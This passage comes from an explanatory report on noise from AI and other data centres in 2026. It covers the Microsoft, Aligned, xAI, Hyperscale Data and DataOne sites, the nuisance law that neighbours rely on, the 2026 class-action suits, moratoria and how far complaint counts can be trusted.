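Microsoft's own construction hours allowed work past sunset. Tom's Hardware reports them as 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. The second noise came from commissioning, months before Microsoft announced in June that the building was operational.

In its *Update on our investigation of humming sound at our Mount Pleasant datacenter* (2026), Microsoft said on 15 April that the hum came from cooling fans running at high speed. It said the noise met the local ordinance, but it had not expected the tone to travel so far. It promised to adjust the fans by 20 April, limit their speed and later add sound-reducing parts. On 18 June it said the changes had "fully resolved the issue", citing its independent monitoring and several neighbours. Three residents sued on 1 July, and on 20 July Microsoft was still working on short-term measures.

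Slowing the fans by 20% would cut their noise by about 5 dB, so the spring improvement could well have been real. But the fans have to run faster in July than in April, and Microsoft's update includes no sound readings for either month.

### West Jordan, Utah

Neighbours of the Aligned Data Centers campus in West Jordan, near Salt Lake City, had little say at the start. Aligned converted a former semiconductor factory into one of the campus buildings. A councilmember told the West Jordan Journal (2019) that the conversion needed no council vote because data centres were a permitted use in that industrial zone. Aligned then built the campus in phases.

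Three data centres now stand across the street from Susan Jurges, who has lost her view of the mountains. She told the Salt Lake Tribune that she could bear losing the view but not the noise (Moilanen, 2026, *'I literally just leave my house'*). There is a constant low hum, and generators start at random hours of the day or night, sometimes running for more than two hours. According to her own record, the generators had started nearly every day for two weeks in October 2026.

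A television crew measured 70 decibels about a block from the campus, according to KSL's *Some data center companies are working to be 'good neighbors'*. Aligned replied that it complies with state and local guidelines, and that its backup generators are mostly idle apart from brief tests, grid emergencies and planned outages.

Both accounts could be partly true. Suppose the campus has 60 generators and staff test each one separately for half an hour a month. Every engine would be idle more than 99% of the time, yet neighbours would hear 30 hours of engine noise a month, or about an hour a day. However, tests do not easily explain engines starting at night, because operators can choose when to test. Aligned's records of each engine's running hours would resolve the disagreement.

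KSL also visited a smaller DataBank site in Utah and could not hear it from the nearest neighbourhood. The few people KSL contacted there had no complaints. DataBank's chief operating officer, Joe Minarik, said the company invests heavily in dampening noise and always stays below local limits.

### What neighbours have to prove

Most of the 2026 noise suits rely on private nuisance, an old legal claim that someone has interfered substantially and unreasonably with a neighbour's use and enjoyment of their property. The details vary by state, but plaintiffs generally have to show that:

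- the defendant caused the interference, either knowingly or through carelessness
- it would significantly disturb an ordinary person, not just someone unusually sensitive
- it is unreasonable, given the seriousness of the harm, the usefulness of the activity, the character of the neighbourhood and how easily the defendant could have prevented it

A company that keeps running its fans after months of complaints will struggle to claim that it didn't know about the problem. It may be harder for a plaintiff to show that the noise would disturb an ordinary person. If the tone is as faint as the one at Great Oak, someone with keen low-frequency hearing could lose the case even if the noise badly disrupted their sleep.

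Plaintiffs often also claim public nuisance, which is harm to a right that the whole community shares, and negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care.

Meeting the local noise ordinance helps a company defend against a nuisance suit but does not guarantee that it will win. An ordinance sets the same limit for many homes, whereas a nuisance case depends on how the noise affects particular people. WilmerHale's *Data Centers in Court* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, includes compliance with permits and noise standards among the arguments that a site is reasonable. Weitz & Luxenberg's *Can You Sue for Data Center Noise or Pollution?*, which a plaintiffs' firm wrote to attract clients, stresses that a site within the rules can still be a nuisance. Both can be right, because compliance is evidence for a court to weigh. Breaking the rules weakens a company's position, since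 plaintiffs can use an official notice of violation to show that the company knew about the noise.

Defendants can also point out that a plaintiff moved in after the noise started, a defence WilmerHale lists too. In most states, that counts against the plaintiff but does not defeat the claim by itself.

Courts have traditionally been more tolerant of construction noise because building is an ordinary use of land, cannot be done silently, and is temporary. Neighbours therefore usually need to show that the contractor worked unreasonable hours or took too little care. A lawsuit can also take longer than the building work, so an order to stop may come too late.

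Compensation is also smaller for a temporary nuisance. Courts typically award the value of the lost use of the home while the nuisance lasted, whereas for a permanent one they may award the fall in the home's market value. In the earlier house-price example, a nuisance that a buyer would pay $1,000 a year to avoid amounted to a loss of $20,000 if permanent but only $1,450 if it lasted 18 months. For 1,000 households, that is $20 million or $1.45 million. Several of these suits rely on a federal route that generally requires large class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, to have more than $5 million at stake. The 1,000 households would not reach that threshold for 18 months of construction, but would for ten years of it, at $7,900 each.

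The gap is narrower in practice because plaintiffs can also claim for distress, and many states treat a hum that the operator could reduce as a continuing nuisance and award damages only for past losses. The calculation still helps explain why neighbours mostly sue over noise from operation. Construction is more likely to lead to a lawsuit when its effects continue after the work ends, as in the Newton County suit against Meta over silted wells.

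A successful lawsuit would not necessarily stop a data centre's noise. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court let a cement plant keep running provided it paid its neighbours for the permanent damage. A court might well treat a data centre worth billions of dollars the same way.

### The noise suits of 2026

By the summer of 2026, residents had filed at least half a dozen noise suits against data centres that year, Facilities Dive reported. These are the main ones against AI sites:

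| Site | Filed | Defendants | Proposed class | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dowagiac, Michigan | 26 May | Alliance Cloud Services, owned by Hyperscale Data | Households within 1 mile | Active on 28 July |
| Vineland, New Jersey | 26 May | DataOne | Households within 1 mile | Withdrawn on 19 June |
| Southaven, Mississippi | 8 June | xAI, SpaceX and MZX Tech | More than 10,000 people | Active on 28 July |
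| Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | 1 July | Microsoft | Households within 1.5 miles | Microsoft still working on the noise on 20 July |
| Vineland, first suit to name DataOne's partners | 2 December | Microsoft, Nebius and DataOne | More than 10,000 people allegedly harmed | Too recent for a ruling |

As of mid-July, WilmerHale knew of no data-centre noise suit that had reached trial or summary judgment (a ruling on the evidence without a trial). The closest precedents involve cryptocurrency mines, which also run computers and fans around the clock. A Texas court refused to dismiss one such case, allowing the residents to demand the company's internal records. A dispute in Tennessee ended with an agreement to shut the mine down.

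Jason Haley and two other Southaven residents are suing over the gas turbines that power xAI's data centres. Miner, Barnhill & Galland's *Class Action Lawsuit Against xAI, SpaceX, and MZX Tech* (2026), by lawyers for the plaintiffs, lists five claims: private nuisance, public nuisance, negligence, negligent infliction of emotional distress, and negligence *per se*, which means breaking a law meant to protect people like the plaintiffs.

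The residents allege that the number of turbines rose from three to 57 in less than a year, according to *Data Centers in the Crosshairs* (2026), a guide by Crowell & Moring, a law firm that defends companies. If the turbines were equally loud and far away, that would have raised their noise by almost 13 dB. The residents' readings reached 70 dB(A), which they say broke the local ordinance. They also allege that the companies did nothing to limit the noise beforehand and then misled officials about fixing it.

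Haley, who lives half a mile from the site, told WBHM (2026) that the sound comes through the house and prevents sleep. Claims of disturbed sleep are easier to support than claims of heart effects, because nobody has yet studied the health of data-centre neighbours over time. If xAI's promised switch to quieter permanent turbines works, it would reduce future harm but would not resolve the claim for past noise.

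In July the Justice Department asked to join the NAACP's separate air-pollution suit against xAI and have it dismissed, partly on the grounds that the plant matters to national security and the growth of AI, WilmerHale reports. A court later rejected xAI's own request for dismissal, Earthjustice announced on 30 October.

The residents of Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, claim private nuisance and negligence, and mention bright lights as well as noise. Garret Ostergaard, who has worked for the local police, said he gave up a night shift because the noise made it hard to sleep during the day. David and Joy Wade said they now hear a distracting hum on their patio in the evenings.

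The residents' strongest evidence may be Microsoft's own statement that its fans produced a tone that travelled further than it expected. Their arguments about sound measurement are weaker. They complain of a hum they can hear, so their better argument is that dB(A) readings give less weight to low-frequency sound. Instead they argue that the readings miss much of the noise because it is infrasound, which is generally too low to hear. They also cite outdoor levels of 48 to 60 dB(A), but the same range appears in the first Vineland suit, so it describes data centres in general and not the noise at their homes.

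Crowell & Moring calls such suits a coordinated campaign by plaintiffs' lawyers, who reuse a template and recruit clients through advertising. The Wisconsin complaint gives this some support, as it refers to the data centre at one point as "the Landfill", apparently left over from an earlier suit. Microsoft has nevertheless acknowledged the hum that the complaint describes.

A former factory in Dowagiac, Michigan, became a cryptocurrency mine and now also runs AI computing. Residents allege excessive noise since the site began operating in March 2022, according to *Michigan Data Center Faces Class Action Lawsuit*, but Mogg (2026), in *Residents In Michigan Are Suing A Data Center Over Noise Pollution*, dates the problem to 2024. One neighbour compared the noise to a clogged vacuum cleaner running day and night in the living room.

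In March 2026 the city passed its first industrial noise ordinance, with limits of 65 dB(A) by day and 55 dB(A) at night. It has since fined the company, which disputes the findings. Boring describes the site's noise as allegedly below the daytime limit. This would be consistent with the fines if the noise is constant, because a steady 60 dB(A) would meet the daytime limit but exceed the night one.

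Hyperscale Data's chief executive, William Horne, blamed the noise on a vented wall in the cooling system and promised in July to seal it. He offered to buy the homes of anyone still unhappy afterwards. Some residents do not want to sell, including Marjorie Finn, whose family has owned its house for about 100 years. The company plans to expand from 30 to 340 megawatts, which would add about 10 dB with the same kind of cooling, so sealing the wall might not be enough.

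**Vineland.** Scott Montgomery and Mike Gentile, who had complained about the noise in the spring, filed the first suit, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey Neighbors Sue Over Humming Noise From Data Center*. The judge questioned whether they had shown that the case belonged in federal court, and they withdrew it a week later but kept the right to file again. The withdrawal does not show whether the noise was a nuisance.

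TechSpot's *Families who can't sleep near a New Jersey data center* (2026) reports that two earlier Vineland noise suits named only the campus owner. According to EconoTimes, the December suit also names Nebius and Microsoft, which the plaintiffs say took part in decisions about the site's power supply. If a court accepts that argument, companies that rent computing power could be liable for noise at sites they do not own.

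In all the class actions, defendants can argue that the residents' experiences differ too much for one case. If sound weakened only by spreading out, the noise would be 12 dB louder at a house a quarter of a mile from a data centre than at one a mile away. Hills, traffic and thicker walls would widen the differences. A court could respond by dividing the class into smaller groups or by requiring separate cases, which few households could afford.

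### Suing before construction

Miles Crosby and Jennifer Singleton sued Colleton County, South Carolina, on 9 January 2026 over a proposed data centre campus, alleging that it threatened their property with noise, light, air and water pollution, among other things. Atkins uses the case in *When the Hum Never Stops* to argue that nuisance law is a poor tool for noise because it addresses past harm to individuals instead of managing the risk to a whole community.

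Courts rarely stop a project for a nuisance that hasn't happened yet unless harm is almost certain. The plaintiffs are right that data centres produce noise, but that doesn't establish how much noise will reach a particular house. A sound study would be better evidence.

Challenges to the approval itself have worked better. Residents and a homeowners' association challenged the rezoning for the Prince William Digital Gateway, a plan for up to 37 data centres in Virginia, and a court ruled that the county had not given proper public notice. The residents did not have to prove that the data centres would be noisy. An appeals court upheld the ruling in March 2026. According to *Construction of data centers booms, as does opposition* (Juriga and Ray, 2026), the two developers have since given up. Officials said that the county had spent over $1.7 million defending the project. WilmerHale counts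 more challenges to approvals than nuisance suits.

### Moratoria, cancelled projects and polls

Most opposition never reaches a court. By mid-2026 there were at least 833 activist groups in 49 states, according to Sultana and Ahmed. Juriga and Ray cite the research project Data Center Watch, which found that opponents helped block or delay at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Sultana and Ahmed give two totals for 2025, $130 billion and $156 billion. With either total, the first-quarter figure is more than three times the 2025 quarterly average. Delayed projects may still go ahead, so these totals don't measure lost investment.

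Dozens of towns and counties have proposed moratoria, or temporary bans, on new data centres. Champaign County, Illinois, adopted a one-year ban in April, and Loudoun County paused approvals in November. At least 15 states have considered a moratorium. Proposals failed in New Hampshire and Wisconsin, and Maine's governor vetoed a bill because it had no exception for a project that the town of Jay overwhelmingly supported. In July New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, pausing permits for data centres that use 50 megawatts or more.

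In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, only 21% of Americans supported building new data centres in the country, and 14% would support one in their own community. The rest were not necessarily opposed. Most respondents probably don't live beside a data centre, so the poll reflects people's expectations more than neighbours' experience.

Noise seems to be a minority concern before a data centre exists. Residents of Champaign County were worried about energy and water. Juriga and Ray report that, nationally, opponents of proposed sites usually cite electricity and water, while neighbours of existing sites complain about noise and pollution. Other suits concern secrecy during approval, according to Business Law Today's *Emerging Data Center Litigation*. Construction noise hardly features in these national accounts, although it dominates the complaints in places such as Conover. A cancelled project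 is not necessarily evidence of unbearable noise.

The evidence that data centres have raised household electricity bills is weaker than public concern might suggest. Juriga and Ray compared states that have gained a data centre of at least 100 megawatts with states that have none. They found no systematic sign that households paid more in the states with data centres, and attributed most of the recent rise in residential prices to inflation. However, state averages can hide increases at a single utility, and future costs could be higher. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states including Virginia, spent $16.4 billion in its July 2026 auction for future power supply. Its independent monitor attributed $6.3 billion of that to data centres.

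### What complaint counts can show

JLARC found that about 10% of Virginia's data centre sites had caused noise problems. This is the best available complaint rate, and it means that most sites there had drawn no known complaints. Operators can also cite repairs like Microsoft's and Amazon's, and local governments can cite the taxes they collect. When Novva, another data centre company in West Jordan, expanded, Mayor Dirk Burton called it "good neighbors" (City of West Jordan, 2025).

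The rate among sites close to homes could be higher. The 15 sites that caused complaints were about 10% of the total, which implies roughly 150 sites. Fewer than 40% of these, or fewer than 60, are within 500 feet of residential land. If all 15 were in that group, at least a quarter of the nearer sites would have caused complaints, but the share would be lower if some were farther away. JLARC counted sites rather than people affected, so a site that kept one household awake counted the same as one that disturbed a thousand.

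Complaints can overstate how many people a site affects. One person may complain dozens of times, so the more than 100 complaints in Vineland may have come from far fewer households. Press coverage and advertisements by law firms can also prompt people to report noise they had put up with.

Complaint counts can also leave people out. Mount Pleasant said it had received no formal noise complaints about Microsoft's properties since April, All About Industries reports, even though residents sued in July. Neighbours had instead written to the state regulator, spoken to Microsoft or contacted lawyers, and Ostergaard reported seeing numerous complaints while working for the police, so each organisation would have a different total.

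A company can reduce complaints without reducing the noise. DataOne's chief executive told WHYY that the company had bought most of the homes within a few hundred feet of its Vineland site, and that its employees would live in them. The people living closest to the generators would then work for the company that runs them, and would probably be the least likely to complain. Buying the homes may still have been the fairest solution for their owners.
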